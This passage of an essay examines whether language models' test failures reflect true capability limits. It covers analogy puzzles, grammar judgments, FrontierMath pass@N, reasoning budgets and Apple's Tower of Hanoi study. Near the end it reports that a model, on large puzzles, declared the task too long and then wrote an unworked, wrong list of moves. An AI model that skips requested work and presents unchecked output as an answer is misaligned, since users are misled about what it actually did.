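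### Shuffled alphabets

Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat people on several kinds of analogy problems, including letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. The answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place forward. Critics suspected that the models were relying on the ordinary alphabet, which appears very often in their training data.

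Hodel and West tested this suspicion in *Response* (2023) with a made-up alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell put 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet out of order, and in some problems replaced the letters with symbols. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate on reordered alphabets, while people stayed about as accurate, according to the summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026). Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' analogical reasoning was less robust and general than people's.

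Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the new problems also required counting. The problems used a shuffled alphabet beginning *x y l k w b f z t*. A solver might be shown that *q a h v* becomes *q a h m* and have to change *k w b f* in the same way. In this alphabet, *m* comes two places after *v* and *t* comes two places after *f*, so the answer is *k w b t*. Someone who understood the analogy would still get it wrong if they lost count.

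So that GPT-4 wouldn't have to count letter positions itself, the researchers used a version that could write and run code. They didn't tell it to use code or explain that positions mattered. GPT-4 typically wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, then worked out the rule itself. The human scores came from 99 people on one-letter steps and 97 on two-letter steps, with six problems each. GPT-4 scored clearly below them without code, but its score with code was not significantly different from theirs.

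GPT-4 with code performed at a human level but still made many errors. It solved 40 of 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps. Of its 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed another rule that also fitted the example, such as swapping two letters when the intended rule was to sort them. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar share, 39%, among people's errors.

The version with code could also write out its reasoning before answering, whereas Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to provide only the answer. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning rather than from counting with code. A third version with written reasoning but no code would have separated the two effects.

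One set of problems does suggest that counting was the difficulty. Ten problems required GPT-4 to extend a sequence by a two-letter step. On nine, it didn't use code to measure the step, treated it as one letter, and failed. On the tenth, it measured the step with code and succeeded. It could write out its reasoning on all ten, so that alone wasn't enough to solve them. But these are only ten problems, and GPT-4 itself chose when to use the code.

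Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether the models understood the made-up alphabets. If such a check shows that a model can reliably name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, but the model still fails analogies that need only that one step, then trouble with counting is a poor explanation for the failures.

Memorisation is a less likely explanation for GPT-4's success. The problems had appeared online before its training data ended, but its score with code was nearly the same on an alphabet that Webb and colleagues invented. Their results therefore undermine the conclusion that GPT-4 couldn't solve these analogies, but only partly support the claim that difficulty with counting caused its failures.

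### Asking for a judgment or reading the probabilities

A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, so researchers who can see those probabilities can test its grammar without asking it anything. They check whether it gives "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They could instead number the two sentences and ask the model which is more grammatical, but then it must also understand the question, compare the sentences and reply with the right number.

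Hu and Frank tried both methods on 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Most of the sentence pairs, 650 of them, came from a standard collection. The models generally scored higher when Hu and Frank read the probabilities. Some of the smaller models did little better than chance when they had to give a judgment.

Of these disputes, this one offers the cleanest comparison, because the only change was to remove the explicit question. The models and sentences stayed the same, and random guessing would score 50% under either method.

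The difference between the methods was smaller for larger models, although for grammar this was only just significant (p = 0.046). Hu and Frank found a similar pattern when they tested one model at ten stages of its training on predicting the last word of a passage. Its direct predictions became good early on, while its answers to an explicit question about the next word took longer to catch up. A weak model may therefore appear to lack an ability only because it handles the question badly. Question wording is probably a less convincing explanation when a large modern model scores poorly on grammar.

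Their other comparison is harder to interpret. They had models either produce an answer or choose one from a fixed set, but removing the need to produce an answer also makes a lucky guess more likely. In one puzzle, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer. A model that guesses between those two will be right half the time, but it would almost never produce $1.50 by guessing.

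Guessing matters more for weak models because of how Hu and Frank measured the gap. They subtracted the log odds of producing the right answer from the log odds of choosing it, where the log odds for a success rate *p* are log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. A model with no skill that produced the right answer 1% of the time and chose it 50% of the time by guessing would have a gap of 4.6. A strong model that produced it 90% of the time and chose it 95% of the time would have a gap of 0.7. Guessing could therefore create the pattern they predicted, although the link between model size and the gap was not statistically significant on these puzzles.

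Reading probabilities can also make the comparison unfair to people. Hu and other colleagues had used the method to re-examine an earlier claim by Dentella, Günther and Leivada that language models judge grammar poorly. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that applying different standards to people and models overestimates AI performance. They are right about the comparison, because people and models haven't taken the same test if only the people have to give an opinion. Researchers can't read probabilities from a person's head, and the nearest equivalent is probably to time how quickly people react to a word. But the objection has less force against a claim about the model alone, since a model that reliably gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones is sensitive to grammar.

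### Do models lag behind people in comprehension?

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models with questions about short statements and concluded that they understood language less well than people, who answered about 90% of the questions correctly. In one item, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no, because the text doesn't mention anyone kissing her, but a reader might assume that someone kissed her back.

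In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half saw the statements and the question together, as in the original study, and scored 85.2%. The other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared, and scored 73.0%. The original human score was a little higher than 85.2%, partly because it included two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red.

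GPT-4 and Falcon, another model in the original study, beat the people who couldn't reread. Rakshit and colleagues think this is the better comparison, because people usually take in language once and in order. But the people who could reread worked under conditions closer to the models', since a model can refer back to every word in its prompt. Those people still beat all the original models, so this part of Dentella and colleagues' result held up.

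The stronger evidence against their conclusion comes from Llama-2-70B, one of the same models, which had scored below people when it answered in words. When Rakshit and colleagues instead compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", the correct answer had the higher probability on every item. As with grammar, removing the demand to produce an answer revealed an ability that the original score had missed. The newer models o1-mini and GPT-5 also answered every item correctly, which shows that a language model can do the task but doesn't explain why the older ones failed.

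Grading errors also lowered the models' scores. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people review 840 longer answers that the models had given, and counted a mark as mistaken if at least 80% of an answer's reviewers disagreed with it. By that standard, 191 answers marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong, so correcting the marks raised the models' score by a net 16 percentage points. This correction doesn't affect the direct comparison with people, because they had given only one-word answers.

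The original authors do not seem to have replied directly. *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, an earlier paper by Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025), argued that making models larger did not bring their comprehension up to the human level.

### Failures that survive the changes

Some failures are hard to blame on an auxiliary demand. Firestone gives the example of nine image-recognition networks that couldn't judge whether two shapes were the same. Giving the networks human eyesight wouldn't help, because people did better with that eyesight. People and networks chose between the same two answers. The shapes weren't especially suited to people either, since ducklings, pigeons and insects can manage similar tasks.

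Among these tests, the best candidate for a capability limit in a recent language model involves garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "As the cook stirred the soup boiled over", most readers first think the cook stirred the soup. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and five families of models on seven kinds of difficult sentence, using the same set-up. GPT-5 scored 93.7% on the other kinds but only 46.8% on garden-path sentences. General trouble with the instructions or the answer format should have lowered both scores.

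The choice of question may still excuse some low scores. If a test presents "While the cook stirred the soup boiled over" and asks whether the cook stirred the soup, "yes" is a sensible guess even though the sentence doesn't state it. A test that requires "no" would penalise that guess. Testers could avoid this problem by asking only what boiled over. Adding a comma after "stirred" would probably raise the score too, but it would remove the difficulty the sentence is meant to test.

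## Giving the model more attempts, computing time and tools

Testers can give a model more computation by letting it try again, reason for longer or use tools. If its score rises, the original score was below the model's limit. If the score then levels off, adding more of that resource has stopped helping, though a different resource might still raise it.

### Counting repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. Researchers use pass@N for the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts, and pass^N for the share it solves in all N. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chances are:

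at least one success in N attempts: 1 − (1 − *p*)^N

N successes in N attempts: *p*^N

With *p* at one half and four attempts, the first chance is 94% and the second is 6%.

In the invented test from the first section, the model got 20 of the hardest 100 questions right. It might always solve those 20 and never the other 80, in which case pass@32 would still be 20%. Or it might have a 20% chance of solving each question, in which case pass@32 would be 99.9%. A single run can't distinguish the two cases, although the first looks much more like a limit.

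Pass@N is only informative if the answers are hard to guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing would give a pass@10 of 94%. Pass@N also gives the model credit for a correct answer among many wrong ones, even if the model couldn't have said which was correct. A person who asks the model a new question usually has no answer key for picking out the correct answer.

### GPT-5 on FrontierMath

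In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for a plateau in pass@N as N increased. Some earlier experiments had suggested that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N. If so, each doubling of N would add the same number of points, and the score would approach 100% with enough attempts. FrontierMath suited this test because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions that are hard to guess.

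Burnham ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3:

| Attempts (N) | pass@N | Points gained by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If that continued, the next doubling would add 0.5 points and later ones nothing. Burnham allowed for gains continuing slightly longer and guessed that the score would level off below 50%. The result is similar if each gain is instead 70% of the previous one, which is close to the average ratio in the table. Future gains would then total 1.5 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.7), or 3.5 points, and the curve would level off just under 50%. But as Burnham acknowledged, the data also fit a curve that keeps rising very slowly forever.

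To check the estimate, he drew ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved in any run, and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It failed all 1,000 times. If a quarter of the 125 had been solvable within 100 attempts, ten random ones would all have stayed unsolved only about 5% of the time, so it is unlikely that a large share of them were solvable.

It couldn't rule out problems on which GPT-5 had a very small chance. Burnham imagined a problem with ten steps, where the model has an even chance of getting each step right. It would complete all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The number of attempts *n* that gives an even chance of at least one success satisfies

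(1 − 1/1024)^*n* = 1/2

which makes *n* about 709. Burnham would still count such a problem as within reach. If all ten of his test problems had been like this, 1,000 further attempts would have had a 38% chance of producing no success at all.

Burnham then pooled these runs with the others that Epoch had collected, for a total of 127 runs by various models. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The runs fell into six groups, and 140 of the solved problems were solved by more than one group, so the models seemed to be good at much the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group had solved.

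He estimated what unlimited reruns of all these models would add:

| Step | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once so far | 57 | 57% |
| More runs of GPT-5 | 1 | 58% |
| More runs of ChatGPT Agent | 6 | 64% |
| More runs of every other model | 6 | 70% |

The figure for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, comes from the same kind of extrapolation. Doubling its runs from 8 to 16 had added 4 points, so Burnham expected the next three doublings to add 3, 2 and 1. He had too few repeated runs to do this for the remaining models, so he assumed that they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent. He also assumed that the three gains would come from entirely different problems. Any overlap would lower the total, so he meant 70% as a generous cap.

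That left 30% of the benchmark. Burnham estimated that 10% of the problems were faulty, a little above Epoch's original estimate of 7%, and concluded that the other 20% were likely too hard for the models of the time. But the 2026 audit led Epoch to correct or remove 43% of the problems in these tiers, far more than Burnham had assumed. Some of the 20% were therefore probably faulty, which may explain part of the plateau. The audit left 57% of the problems unchanged, the same share that the pooled runs had solved. This may be a coincidence, because some faults are harmless and a model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake.

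### Later models and the 70% cap

Newer models soon did in one run what GPT-5 had not done in 32. Before the test was corrected, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3. On the corrected test, Epoch's score for Claude Fable 5 was 87%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the harder Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

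The cap applied only to the models of October 2025 on the uncorrected test, so none of this refutes it. Someone could refute it only by rerunning those models until they passed 70%. As estimated, more attempts would probably have gained GPT-5 little on the test as it stood, but it would have been wrong to treat that plateau as a limit on language models in general.

Burnham had also suggested treating later progress as a gain in reliability if new models mostly solved problems that some earlier run had solved, and as a gain in capability if they solved problems that no run had ever solved. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% could in principle have come entirely from the 57% of problems that earlier models had solved at least once. Fable 5's 87% could not have done so on an unchanged test, because at least 30 points would have had to come from new problems. But the corrections made some old problems solvable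 for the first time, so the totals alone don't show how much of the rise was new capability.

### Limits on reasoning

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, or fragment of text, it produces. Writing out its reasoning therefore gives it more computation, and it can refer back to what it has written. There are mathematical proofs that some computations are too much for a transformer that has to answer immediately. Many recent models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and testers often add a limit on the total number of tokens.

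Epoch AI usually allowed 100,000 tokens per problem in 2025. GPT-5 scored 25% under that limit and exceeded it on 3% of the problems. When Burnham allowed ten times as many tokens, the score rose to 29% and the model never ran out, so he used the larger budget for his 32 runs. The problems cut off by the smaller limit can explain at most three of the four points gained. The rest may be luck, or the smaller limit may have affected some attempts that stayed within it. Epoch now allows 1,000,000 tokens and makes the model submit an answer once it has used 660,000.

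Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) made a much broader comparison in *GIM*, running 11 models at several reasoning settings on 820 problems that combine different kinds of reasoning. They estimated each model's ability on a statistical scale that accounts for problem difficulty. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised several models' estimated ability by 0.6 to 0.9 units, about as much as the difference between two leading models. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, lost about one unit when they switched its reasoning off.

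The gains shrank at the highest effort settings, with GPT-5.4 Pro improving by only 0.012 units between the top two, well within the margin of error. More effort can also lower a raw score for reasons unrelated to ability. At its highest setting, the ordinary GPT-5.4 returned cut-off or empty responses 2.3% of the time, and its average dropped slightly below the score at the next setting down. When Patel and colleagues treated those responses as missing instead of wrong, the highest setting again scored higher.

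### A plateau that disappeared

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by experimenting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one model's scores under two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that the model could keep using them.

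| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the model could keep only notes, each increase in reasoning effort added less than the last: 21.1 points, then 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4. Someone who extrapolated these gains as Burnham did would have expected a ceiling in the 60s, or perhaps the low 70s. But the model was held back by its memory, and it scored at least 98% at every one of these effort settings when it could keep its reasoning. Keeping the reasoning also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% score compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% score with notes only.

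How the model compares with people also depends on the set-up. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the games, so a score of 62.7% looks below human level. But when GPT-6 Astra kept its reasoning between moves and ran at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so this second set-up is arguably fairer. ARC Prize still reports both because it wants one simple set-up that treats every developer's models alike, and because it thinks a truly general AI should manage with its own notes.

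### Search and other tools

Reasoning for longer doesn't help much if the model lacks a fact it needs. In Burnham's pooled runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other group of runs had solved. It was the only system with web search, and some of the problems call for adapting obscure published results. Search is the obvious explanation, but ChatGPT Agent differed from the other systems in more than its tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

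A tool may also change what the test measures. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that it had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding relevant papers is a useful research skill, but it is different from working out the mathematics unaided.

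ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with the ability to write and run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers, planners and other programs for the games. Human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together and excludes them from the comparison with people.

### $300 a problem

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It works without human help but can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours.

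GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. These scores are not below human, because no person had resolved any of the conjectures. Every failed attempt ended when the $300 budget ran out, so the failures don't show whether the model could have succeeded with a larger budget.

The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets:

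| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

This brought the total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Problems 548 and 571 show that a single attempt can easily miss something the model is able to do. But the model also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five at each, without resolving any. As Burnham's ten-step example shows, a model can fail a handful of times and still have a small chance of success.

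Even the 3% score depended on how the researchers applied the budget. GPT-6 Astra had no published price when they tested it, so they used the price of an older model. GPT-6 Astra's real price was about twice as high, so attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to about $550. The model disproved problem 1 during this run at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the result because it had gone over the limit. With a $500 limit, the score would have been 3 out of 68, or 4%.

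Writing the proof in Lean adds more work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model might therefore find a correct argument but use up its $300 before finishing the formal proof.

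According to a September 2026 Live Science article, *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to find a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds. If all the agents worked the whole time, that comes to 880,000 agent-hours, over 12,000 times the 72 hours that the Erdős test allowed for a conjecture.

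The problems and set-ups were different, so the two results don't measure how much the extra computing helped. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that announcements of AI solutions to open problems often leave out the failures, the costs and how much people guided the model. The contrast between the results still shows that a 3% score at $300 a problem is a poor guide to what a company can achieve with thousands of agents, so the score needs to be reported with its budget.

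### "Cannot" and "does not always"

More attempts can show that a model can solve a problem, but not that it does so reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, measured both ability and reliability on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

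The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variations that need the same skill but change details such as the names or layout. The benchmark's makers kept questions only if at least one of several leading models had got them wrong in four attempts. This selection makes the failure rates higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions, although nearly all of the 18 models in the main results came out after the questions were written.

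Each model answered every question six times without tools, and the researchers used the six answers to estimate pass@4 and pass^4. If a model was right five times out of six, any four of its answers must include a correct one, so the question counts fully towards pass@4. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers avoid the wrong one, so the question counts only 33% towards pass^4. For a whole family, pass@4 requires at least one success in 16 attempts, while pass^4 requires all 16 to succeed.

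| Model | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85.4% | 60.9% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues concluded from the near-perfect family pass@4 scores that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the capability. But that score is very lenient, because a model only has to solve the easiest of the four variations once. The scores for single questions don't support this conclusion for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its pass@4 and pass^4 are only 0.4 points apart, so nearly all of its failures were on questions that it got wrong every time. The gap is 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model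 that often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model never got right, and half came from inconsistent answers.

Even the consistent failures were usually narrow. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family of four, it usually had trouble with only that one and answered the other three correctly every time. So a model may be unable to count the mugs in one particular picture under these conditions and still be able to count objects.

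About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in reading images, such as misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, sorted the errors, so this figure is approximate, though a second model arrived at 72%. Many answers were nearly right, with a count off by one or a single wrong item in a list.

When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. Its low score on the mathematical and rule-following tasks therefore came mostly from too little reasoning. The vision score is more likely to reflect a limit of the model, but the researchers would still need to try other changes, such as letting it enlarge parts of the image. Vision scores can still improve with newer models. Claude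 Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on the vision families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%.

The repeated-trial rule didn't apply to people. Four people each tried the original question in every family once, with pen and paper, but none of the variations. They answered 90.8% of the questions in the final benchmark correctly. That figure is high partly because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved.

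We can still roughly bound how people would have done. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of success on each of 16 attempts, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. If people who could do a task once could always do it again, the figure would be 90.8%, the highest possible at this level of accuracy, because getting all 16 right includes getting the first one right. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is slightly above that upper bound, although the difference is within the margin of error. For models between the two bounds, such as Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.5%, we would need to test people under the same rule to find out whether the models are less reliable than people.

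## Separating long tasks from hard ones

Harder questions are often longer. A fifty-step calculation gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a five-step one, even if every step is easy. So when a model's score falls from one difficulty band to the next, the model may be unable to do the harder steps, or it may only be making occasional mistakes that add up over more steps.

### How small errors compound

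Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, its mistakes are independent, and it never corrects them. It then gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps right with probability *p*^*n*.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how quickly this can fall. The player must move a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. Only one disc can move at a time, and a larger disc can never sit on a smaller one. To move the largest disc, the player has to move all the others to the spare peg first and then put them back on top. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *d* discs take at least 2^*d* − 1 moves.

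| Discs | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model that makes one mistake in every thousand moves would usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs and usually fail with ten, although the same simple rule gives every move in both puzzles.

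Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length *H* at which the success rate drops to *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a success rate of one half, *H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point can therefore make a model's longest feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short questions can hide this, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes a model's score.

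The same arithmetic can produce the results of the invented test from the first section, where the model scored 99, 97, 90, 50 and 20 in the five bands. A model that got 99% of steps right would have those scores if the questions took 1, 3, 10, 69 and 160 steps, even if the steps were no harder in band five than in band one.

Real models may not fit the formula's assumptions, so their success rates can be higher or lower than it predicts. If a model corrected nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and its success rate with ten discs would rise from 36% to 90%. Success can also be higher than predicted if mistakes cluster in certain runs. If half of a model's runs were flawless and the other half had an error rate of 1 in 500, the average would still be 1 in 1,000, but the model would solve ten discs 56% of the time.

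Accuracy may drop as the text grows longer, and one mistake may make the next more likely. Later mistakes matter only when the model could otherwise have recovered, not when a single wrong move fails the whole task.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a much-disputed claim that language models fail completely once problems become complex enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could control:

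- **Tower of Hanoi**, with more and more discs.
- **Checker Jumping**, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over each other. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World**, in which the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target order.

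"The Illusion of Thinking" used puzzles to compare versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models that write out long reasoning with versions that don't, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

The results depended on the size of the puzzle. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. With Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy reached zero, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left.

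Shojaee and colleagues then added a solution algorithm to the prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less work than inventing one, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They concluded that current methods may be limited by "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Gary Marcus's reading

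The scientist and author Gary Marcus argued for taking the result seriously in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published by Communications of the ACM. He had argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and break down outside it. Tower of Hanoi is a strong test of that view because it ought to be easy. Herbert Simon solved it with AI in 1957, first-year students write programs for it, and the code is all over the web. A system that had learned the procedure should be able to apply it to eight discs as well as to four. If it fails at eight, its success at four didn't show that it had learned the procedure. The models still had difficulty when they were given the algorithm, which should have removed any that remained.

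Marcus acknowledges that many people would also make mistakes with eight discs, which is the main weakness in this argument. Shojaee and colleagues report no human scores on the puzzles, so their results can't show that the models were below human level. Marcus replies that we built computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that an artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He adds that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a model with gigabytes of it.

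This is a good reason not to trust a language model with a long procedure that nobody checks. It is weaker evidence that the model can't reason, because someone who loses track at move 90 may still understand the puzzle. The model's gigabytes mostly hold what it learned in training and don't give it an error-free record of where the discs are, so they don't settle whether it can reason either.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

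The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Claude Opus largely wrote the comment. Lawsen found that some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. This is an extreme case of the faulty questions discussed earlier.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the answers were too long. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not 13. Some answers included a statement that the model was stopping early to keep the answer short. Lawsen therefore asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran only a few trials.

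The program shows that the models knew the method, or at least could reproduce a well-known piece of code, but not that they could carry out the method by hand, which is what Apple tested. The token limit also can't explain where the collapse happened, as Lawsen concedes. The solution for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens.

An AI safety researcher who repeated part of the experiment found another reason for the falling scores. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would typically say that the task was too long to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then write a wrong list of moves without working it out. This would explain why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles. The researcher also argued that most people wouldn't write out 1,023 moves either, and that recognising when to write a program is a useful part of intelligence. On this view, Apple may have found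 a limit on executing algorithms by hand, but not on reasoning in general. However, the model's refusal to work through long puzzles doesn't explain the failures at seven and eight discs.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the towers of more than twelve discs. They pointed out that the models made mistakes long before they reached their output limit. With ten discs, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, and with eight discs it came around move 40 of 255.

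These early mistakes are good evidence that the token limit didn't cause the failures, but compounding errors would also produce them. A model that makes one mistake per hundred moves will, on average, make its first after about a hundred moves, however long the puzzle is. The team also switched off the random element in DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight discs, which rules out unlucky random choices as the cause. But a model that always picks the most probable next word can still pick the wrong one, and a longer solution gives it more opportunities to do so.

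However, a constant error rate per move doesn't fully explain the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five discs. If we take that to mean 95% of the time, the same accuracy per move would let it solve the puzzle 66% of the time with eight discs, but it almost always failed. Its accuracy per move must have fallen as the number of discs grew.

The failures on River Crossing are even harder to attribute to length. With three pairs, the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude tended to go wrong at about the fourth. A model that solved an 11-move puzzle 5% of the time would be getting only about 76% of its moves right. So the models seem to have had trouble with the individual steps. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

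The experiment with the supplied algorithms is weaker evidence than it seems. If the models already knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi, a reminder wouldn't help, because their mistakes would have come from carrying out the steps. Checker Jumping is less familiar, but the algorithm in that prompt only describes a search that tries each possible move and goes back when stuck. It doesn't identify the right move, so the models still had to find the solution themselves.

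### The replication

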